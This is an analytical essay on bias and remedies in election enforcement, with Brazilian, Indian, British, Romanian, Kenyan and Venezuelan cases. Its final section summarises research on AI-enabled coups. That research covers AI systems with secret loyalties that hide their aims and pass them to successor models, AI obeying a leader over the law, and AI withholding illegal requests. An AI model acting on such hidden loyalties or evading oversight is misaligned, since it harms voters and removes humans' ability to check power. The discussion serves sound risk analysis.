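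This is good evidence that the court did not simply side with Lula, but it is a weak defence of the arrangement, because a future court may be less evenly balanced. The need for speed justifies letting one court issue urgent orders during a campaign. It doesn't require the same court to write the rules months before the campaign or its members to hear appeals months afterwards.

### Who chooses India's election commissioners

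Brazil's difficulty is mostly about how many jobs one body does. In India, the argument is about who gets to sit on it.

India's constitution lets the president appoint election commissioners, subject to any law that parliament makes. For more than seventy years parliament made no law on how to choose them, so in practice the government chose. In November 2022, while the Supreme Court was examining this practice in *Anoop Baranwal v. Union of India*, the government completed the entire appointment process for a new commissioner, Arun Goel, within a day.

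On 2 March 2023 the court ordered a different procedure. Until parliament passed a law, the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice would advise the president together. Neither politician could control the choice alone, since each needed to persuade the other or the Chief Justice.

Parliament passed its law that December, replacing the Chief Justice on the selection panel with a cabinet minister. According to Open Magazine's *Why Is the CJI Missing From the Election Commissioner Selection Panel?*, the petitioners who challenged the law fear that the prime minister and his chosen minister can together decide every appointment. In February 2025, the panel's majority chose Gyanesh Kumar as Chief Election Commissioner over the objection of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, who said the panel should wait for the court.

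The rest of the law gives the government even more discretion over appointments. *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) sets out the relevant sections. The law minister heads a search committee with two senior civil servants. It lists five candidates, but the selection panel may also consider others. A vacancy on the panel does not by itself invalidate an appointment, so on its face the law would protect an appointment made while the opposition's seat was empty.

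India's government argues that a commission's independence doesn't come from having a judge on the panel that picks it. This argument has some merit. A panel that includes the Chief Justice chooses the head of the Central Bureau of Investigation, and opposition parties still accuse the bureau of working for the government. A Chief Justice who helps to choose a commissioner may also have to hear cases about that commissioner's decisions. In its 2023 judgment, the Supreme Court also invited parliament to replace the interim panel.

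But the petitioners' complaint is that one side can now outvote the other every time, so they don't need to show that a judge guarantees independence. A retired judge, or a rule that all three members must agree, would address that complaint as well as the Chief Justice would, although requiring unanimity might leave seats empty.

The case came before Justices Dipankar Datta and Satish Chandra Sharma. The petitions date from 2024, but the hearings began only in May 2026. The attorney general first defended the law on its merits. He then moved towards arguing that two judges should not decide the question, because the constitution requires at least five to decide substantial questions of constitutional interpretation. The petitioners objected that the government had not raised this at the start.

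On 23 September 2026 the two judges split on that point, and Datta refused to refer the case to a larger bench. The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026) reports his reasoning on the panel itself. He thought the law might survive a direct challenge to the exclusion of the Chief Justice, but said it also had to pass a "perception test", since the commission must be seen to act independently. He reasoned that a minister cannot be expected to oppose the prime minister who nominated them, and doubted that such a panel looked as independent as the one the court had set up in 2023. This is close to the reasoning that disqualified Cottenham in *Dimes*.

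Mohanty (2026), in *SC delivers split verdict on plea seeking Constitution Bench reference*, reports that Sharma thought the question important enough for five judges. His view concerns who should decide and doesn't imply that he thinks the law is valid. The two judges did agree to send the matter to the Chief Justice, who will decide how many judges should hear it. They advised against trying a three-judge bench first because that could cause more delay.

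The delay in deciding the legal challenge to India's 2023 law on appointing election commissioners mostly helps the government. The panel created by that law chose all three commissioners in office in 2026, and they have overseen the voter-roll revisions while the case has been pending. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar can serve until January 2029.

Security of tenure offsets some of this. Commissioners serve for six years or until they turn 65, and the law bars reappointment. Parliament can remove the chief only by the difficult procedure it uses for Supreme Court judges, but the government can remove the other two if the chief recommends it. Commissioners can also hope for other jobs after they leave. M. S. Gill, who was Chief Election Commissioner until 2001, later joined the upper house for the Congress party and became a minister. Nothing suggests that he had favoured Congress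 as commissioner, but banning commissioners from political posts for some years after they leave would remove the temptation to favour a party.

### Deepfake alerts in Britain

Britain's Electoral Commission is trying a more modest role, developing an AI system that looks for deepfakes about candidates but cannot remove them. Under the plan described in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026), software scans social media posts and flags suspicious ones, the commission's staff review them, and the commission then warns the candidate or party concerned. It aims to do this within three hours of a deepfake appearing, the same limit Indian platforms have for acting on a takedown notice.

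Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, illustrated the danger with a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. It showed Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, announcing that the vote was cancelled and that she was withdrawing. Rangarajan said the commission should concentrate on fakes like this, which could disrupt the election, and should not judge ordinary arguments between candidates.

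The commission ran a pilot during the local elections of May 2026. The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147, or roughly one in 20,000. Staff judged ten of these (about 7%) to be seriously misleading and referred them to the platforms or the police. If the software had been able to delete what it flagged, it would also have removed the 137 posts that staff did not refer. Because staff reviewed the flags first, these mistakes did not affect the people who wrote the posts, though staff had to view some unpleasant material.

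The figures don't show how many deepfakes the software missed, and it would be hard to find out. If it had missed ten more, staff checking 10,000 random unflagged posts would almost certainly have found none of them.

Separating detection from removal limits what a biased commission could do. It could warn one party in twenty minutes and another in three hours, but it couldn't remove anyone's posts. A record of when the commission flagged each deepfake and when it sent each warning would make this bias fairly easy to spot. But a warning leaves the deepfake online. The candidate can deny it and the platform may take it down, but it may spread before either happens.

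The commission also has almost no power over the platforms' own software. Rangarajan said the commission believed it had detected "algorithmic bias" at election time on at least one platform, which he did not name. He described a feed that, without warning, starts showing people more of their neighbours who hold one political view and fewer who hold another. He added that British law offers no remedy. Without the platform's name, the data or the method, nobody can check the claim, and the platform can't answer it. A law that let the commission demand ranking records would help it find out whether it was right.

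Rangarajan doubts that his commission should monitor social media on a large scale, and would prefer that a national body with more capacity do it. It would probably do the technical work better. But if it answered to a minister, the governing party would control the search for fakes about its own candidates and everyone else's.

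## Court review, notice and appeal

Britain's Electoral Commission has no legal remedy for a biased feed. Elsewhere, people who think an enforcer has treated them unfairly can often ask for judicial review, in which a court examines an official act and can set it aside. Judges usually have more secure jobs than election commissioners, and most governments obey court rulings most of the time.

Court review can undo a biased decision only if five conditions hold. The person affected must know about the decision, have standing (a stake in the matter that the law accepts as grounds to sue), and see the reasons for the decision and the records behind it. The court must rule while a ruling still matters and be able to restore what the person lost. If each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, only about a third of good complaints would succeed (0.8⁵ = 33%).

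### A government unit that judged claims about the government

All five largely held in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*. In April 2023 India's government amended its internet rules to let a central government unit label online content about the government's own business "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left labelled content up risked losing its safe harbour. Kunal Kamra, a comedian known for political satire, and associations of editors and broadcasters challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

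The first two judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel thought the rule made the government a judge in its own cause. He also saw no reason to treat false statements about the government differently from false statements about anyone else. Justice Neela Gokhale replied that a unit isn't biased merely because the government appoints its members, and that an unhappy user could still go to court. The government added that it knows the facts about its own business best. That is probably true, but it better supports publishing a rebuttal, which the government's press office was already doing, than giving the government power over the original post.

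A third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel in September 2024, and the court struck down the rule by two votes to one. Chandurkar found the rule's wording too vague and saw no reason to apply this test to a statement online but not to the same statement in a newspaper.

India's government activated its fact-check unit on 20 March 2024, a month before voting began in the general election. The Supreme Court suspended the unit the next day until the Bombay High Court could decide the case. That interim order protected the election, which had been over for more than three months when the High Court ruled.

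Kamra had advantages that people affected by enforcement software rarely have. The government had published the rule, so he knew about it. The court let him sue before the unit had labelled any of his content, and the judges needed little evidence beyond the text of the rule.

### Finding out about a decision

On 21 August 2026 Meta blocked the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network, a news company in northern India. The police superintendent of Yamuna Nagar district had sent Meta a notice under Section 79(3)(b), the wider of India's two takedown powers, but nobody sent Haryana 24 a copy. The police later said that one of Haryana 24's directors was accused of extortion and had used the page to intimidate the victim. If true, that was a serious reason to act, but the news company had no chance to answer it.

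In *Haryana 24 News Network Private Limited v Union of India*, Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya of the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside on 5 October. Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that he found two faults. The notice came from a superintendent, who ranks below the deputy inspector-general that the rules require, the same defect that the journalist Sachin Gupta had alleged in Uttar Pradesh. The authorities also failed to give the user a copy of the notice when they sent it to the platform. The rules don't mention a duty to do so, but Dahiya treated it as part of natural justice, the principle that people should be able to answer a case against them. Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* reports that he gave the authorities 24 hours to restore the page.

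The High Court's decision is a real improvement, but other High Courts don't have to follow it. Users also get the copy only when the platform does, and the platform then has three hours to act, so most users will still be challenging a removal that has already happened.

The ruling also works better for orders about a named page than for software that looks for copies. Since February 2026, Rule 4(4) of India's internet rules has required large platforms to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under an order. If the police complain about one post and the software then blocks 10,000 copies, the police don't know who posted the copies, so only the platform can notify those people.

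Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta notified members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, that their posts were "unavailable in India". Jha's *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* reports that every notice attributed the restriction to an automated system that Meta runs to comply with the rules. According to the party's petition, none disclosed an order or a reason, so the members did not know who had decided to restrict their posts.

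### Who can sue over informal pressure

Officials sometimes use informal pressure instead of orders. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two American states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms, in emails and meetings, to act against claims about COVID-19 and elections that the officials considered false. A lower court had restricted the officials' contacts with the companies. The Supreme Court threw out that restriction by six votes to three because none of the plaintiffs had standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

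The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* wanted an order about federal officials' future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that one of those officials would soon cause a platform to restrict at least one of them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts like theirs, and had begun doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the plaintiff Jill Hines, a health activist, had shown enough. He feared that officials would learn to apply pressure subtly.

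The majority had a point, because election officials have good reasons to phone a platform about a post that gives the wrong polling date. They might stop if anyone whose post later disappeared could sue. Some pressure also leaves evidence that can support a lawsuit. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the court had unanimously allowed a lawsuit by the National Rifle Association to proceed. The association alleged that a New York regulator had threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with it.

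Still, the test is hardest to meet where pressure works through software. Suppose an official persuades a platform to tighten a filter, and wrongful removals of one movement's posts rise from 100 to 150. Fifty authors have lost posts because of the official, but each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance of being among them. Although the movement as a whole has been harmed, no single member can prove on the balance of probabilities that the official caused their post to be removed.

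In 2026 the Delhi High Court held that a user whose Instagram account Meta had blocked could not bring a writ petition, the direct route for enforcing constitutional rights against public bodies. According to Jha's *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged*, the judge considered that Instagram influences public opinion but performs no public function, so the user needs to file an ordinary civil suit.

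It is less clear what happens when Meta blocks a post because Rule 4(4) requires it to. Manu Jain, who runs the Youth Congress's social media, named two ministries and Meta in his petition of 25 November. According to Biswas's *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* (2026), Meta's lawyer answered that the dispute over the rule was between Jain and the government. Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026) reports that Meta also argued Jain should have gone to its own grievance officer first about the blocked posts. The government could say that no official ordered Meta to remove a birthday greeting. Each of these positions is reasonable alone, but if the court accepted all of them, nobody would have to answer for the block.

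In the Haryana case, Dahiya had rejected the state's similar argument that the company should complain to Facebook first, because the company had never seen the notice it would be complaining about.

### Reasons and records

A person who knows about a decision and can sue over it still has to show what was wrong with it. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court heard a complaint from the operator of an X account called Nehr_Who?, which the government had allegedly blocked more than once. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account* that the court read the blocking order and asked the government's lawyer why the account holder could not see it. A judge who reads a secret order alone can notice that it gives no reasons, but will find it much harder to spot a false statement, because the person most likely to recognise the mistake hasn't read the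 order.

When blocking is automated, the records matter more than the order. Jain claims in a petition that Meta used opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's name and photographs as keywords for blocking. The blocked posts included a wedding invitation, birthday wishes and a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago, which Meta restored the same day. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that its software detects "100% identical copies" and that the company is still refining it.

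The petition's main evidence is that every post contained Gandhi's name or picture. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Youth Congress workers post about Gandhi constantly, so almost any sample of their blocked posts would name or show him. Meta has also blocked material from outside the party, including two Instagram reels that the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) posted about Supreme Court hearings. LiveLaw has brought its own case against Rule 4(4).

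Ordinary image matching could explain both accounts. If the police once had a post removed that contained a widely used photograph of Gandhi, software that matched only the image would block every later post with that photograph, including a wedding invitation. Each match would be "identical" in Meta's sense, and the effect on the opposition would be much the same as blocking a keyword.

The court could test this with a record for each blocked post, showing which earlier item the software matched it to and which order covered that item. Meta presumably has this information, since the software needs an earlier item to match each post against.

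If an enforcer won't hand over its records, judges can also assume that the records would count against it. After Kenya's presidential election in August 2017, the Supreme Court ordered the electoral commission to give the opposition access to its computer servers. The commission largely failed to comply. The majority treated this as support for the claim that someone had interfered with the electronic results, and annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's victory. The inference can be unfair to an enforcer that is merely disorganised. But it gives enforcers a reason to open their logs, and judges can draw it without understanding how the software works.

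### How quickly a remedy loses its value

Interest in a post fades while it is hidden. If its remaining audience halves every *h* hours, then restoring it after *t* hours recovers a share of that audience equal to

2^(−*t* ÷ *h*).

If a post's remaining audience halves every six hours, it halves eight times in 48 hours. A post restored 48 hours after its removal therefore reaches 1/256, or about 0.4%, of the audience it had left when it was removed.

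Six hours is an assumption, and it is generous for some platforms. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), Jürgen Pfeffer, Daniel Matter and Anahit Sargsyan tracked tweets' view counts over time and estimated that the median tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes.

| Time until the post returns | Half-life of six hours | Half-life of 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 4% |
| 24 hours | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
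| 48 hours | 0.4% | Practically nothing |

Real audiences don't shrink as smoothly as the formula assumes, and a court victory may bring a post new readers. The formula is still a fair guide to how little an ordinary post gains from an ordinary lawsuit. *Shrinking reach, silent bans* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Raghav Trivedi, an Indian journalist with 772,000 followers, said Instagram had blocked eight of his videos, each within 30 to 35 minutes of upload. Depending on which half-life applies, between 74% and 93% of the audience would not yet have seen them. No court could have restored the videos in time to reach most of those people.

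Restoring an account or a voter registration stays useful for longer than restoring a single post. Haryana 24 waited 45 days for its ruling and lost whatever it would have posted in that time, but it got its followers back and could go on publishing. A voter whom officials have wrongly struck off can still vote if a court restores the name even a day before the election, but loses that vote if the court acts afterward. Courts can therefore do more good during a campaign by hearing cases about account suspensions and voter rolls before cases about single posts.

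A court can restore an account too late to be of use. On 7 July, the Delhi High Court restored the X account of the Cockroach Janta Party, the pressure group behind many of India's 2026 protests, after the government said it had no objection. Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC Orders Restoration Of Cockroach Janta Party's X Account* (2026) reports the court's observation that the government's concern had ended with the NEET, the national entrance exam for medical colleges. Because the government no longer objected, the case is a poor test of whether the court could have forced it to allow the account back earlier.

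Appeals bodies outside the courts can be cheaper. EU law gives users a statement of reasons, an internal appeal that cannot be decided by software alone, and access to independent dispute bodies. But these bodies normally have 90 days to decide, which is longer than most election campaigns, and platforms don't have to follow their decisions. National regulators also hear complaints about platforms. X lost a court challenge to how Ireland's regulator handles user complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

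### The stay of the Sahyog cases

By mid-2026, four challenges to Sahyog, India's takedown portal, were pending in two High Courts. In Karnataka, X and DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, were appealing the 2025 ruling that upheld the portal. In Bombay, Kamra and a senior lawyer, Haresh Jagtiani, had filed new petitions in February. X mainly argues that officials can order content blocked only under Section 69A, where a committee reviews requests and the grounds for blocking are limited. It says the government has turned a clause about platforms' liability into a second blocking power without those safeguards.

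The government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. On 22 July the court agreed to consider the request and stayed the High Court proceedings, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court postponed Kamra's petition on 11 September without setting a new date, as Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports.

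There is a reasonable case for hearing the challenges together, because two High Courts might reach opposite conclusions about one national portal, and platforms could hardly obey both. But the order stopped the lawsuits and left the portal running, whereas in 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the fact-checking unit while the lawsuit continued. According to government figures that Sinha cites, agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or nearly 2,000 a day. At that rate, they would have sent about 260,000 more between the stay and early December.

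Most of those addresses may well have been scams, and suspending the whole portal would have protected the scammers too. The court could instead have suspended only the portal's use against political posts, or required officials to send every affected user a copy, as Dahiya later did.

The stay does not cover the cases about automated blocking, but they are not moving much faster. Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the Delhi High Court adjourned it to 18 January 2027. The new hearing date is 111 days after the first block he complains about, and elections in Uttar Pradesh and Punjab are due early in 2027.

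### Romania's annulled election

When a court can't restore what a candidate or the voters lost during a campaign, it may still be able to cancel the election. Romania's Constitutional Court did so on 6 December 2024, two days before a presidential runoff, while Romanians abroad were already voting.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly led the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. *Online Election Manipulation Is a Challenge for Democracy* (Wiertz, 2025) describes a coordinated and probably partly automated effort to flood TikTok with messages supporting him. TikTok also failed to enforce its own ban on political advertising and mislabelled some of this material as entertainment. Georgescu declared no campaign spending. The court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI in breach of election law.

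Defenders of the annulment can point out that nothing smaller would have worked. Deleting the videos after the vote would not have changed any ballots, and a fine would not have kept a candidate out of a runoff he had reached unlawfully. Annulment also returns the decision to the voters instead of letting judges choose the winner. The funding is the strongest justification, because a large paid campaign contradicts a declaration of zero spending.

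There are serious objections to the annulment by Romania's Constitutional Court, which had confirmed the first-round result only four days earlier. After that confirmation, the president published intelligence documents about the TikTok campaign, and the court then acted on its own initiative, although no candidate had been able to test the documents in a hearing. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 that courts should cancel elections only in exceptional cases and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Wiertz, though alarmed by the manipulation, also thinks more evidence is needed to establish how far anyone broke the law.

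The court also did not show that the manipulation had changed the result. Georgescu led the third-placed candidate by about 350,000 votes, so he would have reached the runoff anyway unless the manipulation won him about that many. He had barely registered in the polls, so he may have gained that many through TikTok. But many of his supporters voted out of real frustration, and nobody can say how many would have found him without the paid videos.

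The annulment benefited some people in office. The governing Social Democrats had come third, missing the runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes, and the annulment gave them another chance. President Klaus Iohannis, whose term was due to end that month, stayed on until he resigned in February. These interests don't show that the judges were biased, and their decision was unanimous. Still, Elena Lasconi, who would have faced Georgescu in the runoff, also condemned the ruling.

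A low standard of proof would also invite abuse. If fake accounts that support the front-runner are enough to cancel an election, a rival who expects to lose could buy such accounts to get it cancelled.

Officials barred Georgescu from standing in the new election, and the court upheld the ban. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round in May 2025, far more than Georgescu had, and then lost to the centrist mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan. A majority chose Dan, but the court had cancelled the earlier election on evidence that much of the country had no reason to trust. A court that can demand a platform's records during the campaign is less likely to have to decide whether to cancel an election on such evidence.

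### When the incumbent shapes the courts

A court can satisfy every condition on paper and still be useless if the incumbent chose the judges for their loyalty. It may even strengthen the incumbent's claim to have won. Venezuela's supreme court certified Nicolás Maduro's victory in August 2024 although the authorities had not published results from individual polling stations. The opposition had published tally sheets from most of them, which showed that he had lost. The ruling allowed Maduro to cite a court judgment as well as the electoral council's declaration.

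Incumbents can also leave the judges in place and make their work harder. After Kenya's Supreme Court annulled Uhuru Kenyatta's election, he called the judges crooks and promised to "revisit" the matter, and his party's majority in parliament passed a bill making it harder to annul a result. The day before the new vote, the court was due to hear a request to postpone it, but only two judges turned up, too few to hold the hearing. Gunmen had shot the deputy chief justice's bodyguard the previous evening. The opposition leader, Raila Odinga, boycotted the election, and Kenyatta won with 98% of the vote.

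In February 2020, Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled President Peter Mutharika's re-election, partly because officials had altered results sheets with correction fluid. Days before the new election in June, Mutharika's government tried to send the chief justice into early retirement, but other judges blocked the move. Mutharika lost, so the court's remedy worked, although the annulment came more than eight months after the original vote and he governed throughout.

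None of these three disputes was about AI, and paper evidence helped in two of them. Malawians could look at the correction fluid, and Venezuelans could photograph tally sheets. A biased classifier gives ordinary people no comparable evidence. An incumbent with friendly judges could let a case about such a classifier proceed normally, knowing that the court would never order anyone to produce the logs.

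India's courts are more independent than Venezuela's. Judges largely choose their own successors, although the government can delay appointments, and several rulings have gone against the government. Litigants have also been protected by the number of High Courts that can hear similar complaints. A litigant who fails in Karnataka may still succeed in Bombay or Chandigarh, and a government that wanted to control the outcome would have to influence all of these courts. Moving the Sahyog cases to the Supreme Court would give the whole country one clear answer, but that answer would depend on a single court.

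## Advanced AI and the loss of human enforcers

An incumbent who wants to misuse the police, the courts or an electoral body needs the people who work there to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, whose party had lost that year's parliamentary election, declared martial law. He sent troops to parliament and to the National Election Commission, which he suspected of hiding fraud. Many of the soldiers did as little as they could, and some on their way to the commission stopped and waited at convenience stores. Enough members of parliament reached the chamber to vote against martial law about two and a half hours after it was declared. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

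In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse. By advanced AI they mean systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and cyber-attack, and that can control robots. Such systems were far beyond the AI of April 2025, when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

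### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to elections, the argument runs as follows:

1. An office holder who wants to break the rules needs help from many people, any of whom can refuse or report the order.
2. Advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. The AI would obey whoever sets its instructions.
4. That person may gain or lose by the election.
5. Safeguards that depend on people refusing would therefore weaken.

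The number of people matters because every accomplice might talk. Suppose each person who receives an illegal order has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 people, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. If AI cuts the number of people an order requires from 1,000 to 10, the order goes from almost certain to leak to likely to stay secret.

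Human enforcers don't decide independently, because leaders pick subordinates they trust, and a soldier who sees others hanging back finds it easier to do the same. But 1,000 copies of one model would vary even less, since they will mostly obey an order together or refuse it together. The outcome then depends on how the developer trained the model and what instructions the agency gave it.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

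Forethought describes three changes that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. One is singular loyalty, where an AI system obeys one leader or small group above the law. This can happen openly. In one of Forethought's imagined cases, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, the president continues replacing staff with AI, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

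Forethought does not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, because legislators, journalists and the public would push for systems that follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want loyal subordinates even if they aren't planning to seize power. It is also hard to say exactly what a system should do instead, because leaders have legitimate authority and a system must do something when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war or another emergency, a government might deploy systems before anyone has settled such questions.

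A secret loyalty is harder to notice because the system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a senior executive at an AI company, though an official or a foreign government might also try. Researchers have already trained models to hide an aim. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect, and adding it to a major model would have taken a lot of work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI did most of a company's research, fewer people would be there to notice, and a secretly loyal model could help pass its loyalty on to the models that replaced it.

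The third change is exclusive access, where a few people can use much more capable AI than anyone else. Rising training costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Executives or officials might also keep the strongest models to themselves. A party with sole use of an AI with superhuman skill at strategy could find legal loopholes and write persuasive messages that its opponents couldn't match, perhaps without breaking any election rule.

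### A sudden coup and gradual erosion

The title of Forethought's paper suggests a coup in which soldiers or robots surround a parliament. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few in mature democracies, where soldiers usually stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. A democracy whose military robots obeyed one person would lose that protection. Such a coup would be obvious once it happened, and it would replace elections rather than bias them.

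Forethought also describes a slower route, usually called democratic backsliding, in which a head of government removes checks on their own power while working within the political system. Elections continue, and each step may be lawful. This route leads to entrenchment without needing robots, because most of the work of running an election, investigating a campaign or moderating posts is done at a desk.

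One of Forethought's mechanisms for backsliding, selective enforcement, applies directly to elections. Cheap AI labour would let a government use neglected legal powers against its opponents. Campaign finance law, for example, is often so complicated that a determined investigator could find a breach in almost any campaign. A government with 20 investigators has to choose its targets, but one with the AI equivalent of 20,000 could examine every opposition donation while leaving its own party alone.

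The other mechanism is replacing officials who can refuse with AI. Forethought considers this especially worrying in bodies designed to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In January 2021 Donald Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, the Republican official in charge of elections in the US state of Georgia, to "find" 11,780 votes. Raffensperger refused, and a recording of the call reached the press within a day. Software that put a president's instructions first would not have refused, and it might not have disclosed the request.

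Forethought also raises a less direct danger, that a government might have less reason to keep voters prosperous if AI companies came to pay most of the country's taxes. Rulers of oil-rich countries can often ignore their citizens in a similar way, because the state is funded by oil revenue rather than by taxing them. The danger is speculative, but it would make both routes easier by weakening the public's power to resist.

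### How well the premises hold

The people rulers depend on often obey. Moscow's police detained metro passengers without knowing why the system had flagged them, and Venezuela's highest court certified a result that the published tally sheets contradicted. AI would probably make less difference in countries like these, where enforcers already comply, than in places where officials still refuse, as they did in South Korea and Georgia. Established democracies may therefore have more to lose from it than autocracies.

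AI has already replaced some human office work. Meta's language models had taken over about half of its human reviewers' requests by June 2026, and Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. Police forces still need officers to arrest people and keep crowds out of a square. But even an institution that keeps its human staff can lose most of the protection they provide. For example, an officer who signs 480 takedown notices in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, which is hardly enough time to read the post, let alone object to the order.

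It is less certain that AI would obey whoever sets its instructions, because several parties set them. The developer trains the model, the agency that buys it adds its own rules, and an official types the request. In another of Forethought's hypothetical cases, a military trains a system to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and the system sometimes carries out illegal orders. A minister could also discover that the system actually served the company that built it. Or it might serve nobody, if the developer had failed to give it the intended aims, which would defeat the minister's plan without being good for voters.

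The person giving instructions can have a stake in the result. Ministers, party leaders and company owners have all been enforcers with such a stake, even without advanced AI.

Replacing human enforcers with AI might weaken some safeguards but not others. The secret ballot and a published list of people struck off the voter roll don't rely on anyone refusing to obey. AI could in some ways make abuse easier to prove, since software can keep an exact record of every order it receives, whereas an official may forget or lie. But the record helps only if somebody outside the chain of command can read it.

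Experts take the general danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in late 2025 about 24 risks. The panel gave five of them, including power centralisation, a more than 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce them. The figure is a poor estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup, because power centralisation is a broader category. The financial threshold was also fairly low, since $100 billion in damage was enough to count as catastrophic. The panel put all 24 risks above 5%, which may mean that its estimates were too high in general.

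### Slow adoption, scrutiny and competition

Governments are usually slow to adopt new technology, and armies are particularly cautious about weapons that act alone. Forethought accepts this but argues that a rival's progress could force an army to hurry, and that a plotter would not need to automate the whole army because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. The first argument depends on a future arms race, but an incumbent could gain a lot in an election by automating a single office. Slow adoption is therefore a much better argument against a robot coup in the near future than against biased election enforcement. India's election commission flagged about 12.5 million voters in West Bengal using rules that didn't need machine learning.

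Public scrutiny has also stopped some systems. Amsterdam gave up its welfare fraud software after audits found bias, and an Indian court struck down the rule authorizing the government's fact-checking unit. In both cases, people could examine the software or the rule. The instructions an agency gives to a model are easier to hide than a regulation, and officials can change them within hours. Scrutiny is therefore likely to work only if the law requires agencies to publish those instructions or show them to an independent body.

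Competition between developers could keep any one of them from gaining exclusive access to advanced AI. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but doubts that several will survive. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. Three companies are enough to prevent a monopoly, but competition protects voters less from a government that wants a compliant supplier than from a company that wants power, because the government can choose among the companies.

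Another objection is that present systems already suffice for repression, so warnings about superhuman AI may distract people from software that police already use. The comparison of six surveillance systems by Sania, Ziosi and Barez supports the claim that present systems suffice, since Xinjiang's police relied on fairly simple decision rules. The objection is right about priorities in countries like Russia and Myanmar, but it doesn't refute the argument about advanced AI. Xinjiang's rules worked because a very large number of police and officials were willing to act on them, and the argument concerns countries where such people would be hard to find.

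### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, clashed over who decides what a government may do with a company's AI. The department wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the limits in its terms on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said that it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split between the company and the government.

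The department said that it had no plans for mass domestic surveillance, which it considered already illegal, and that a private company should not overrule an elected government about lawful military operations. This argument has some force, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a company with a veto over government policy could also become an enforcer with a stake in the result. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can legally buy data about people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone. A system that could do this for millions of people could also list everyone who had attended an opposition rally.

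Forethought recommends that developers write protections into government contracts, partly because a government cannot change the terms of a signed contract on its own. But a government can punish the developer and sign with another. The protections would be more robust if every major developer insisted on the same terms, or if a legislature put them into law.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

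Since AI might replace the people who refuse illegal orders, an obvious response is to build AI that refuses them as well. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). The paper proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when the person they work for orders it. It compares an agent without this limit to a henchman, loyal to the boss and indifferent to the law. An AI system doesn't have to be a legal person for this to work, because the law can assign it duties without giving it any rights.

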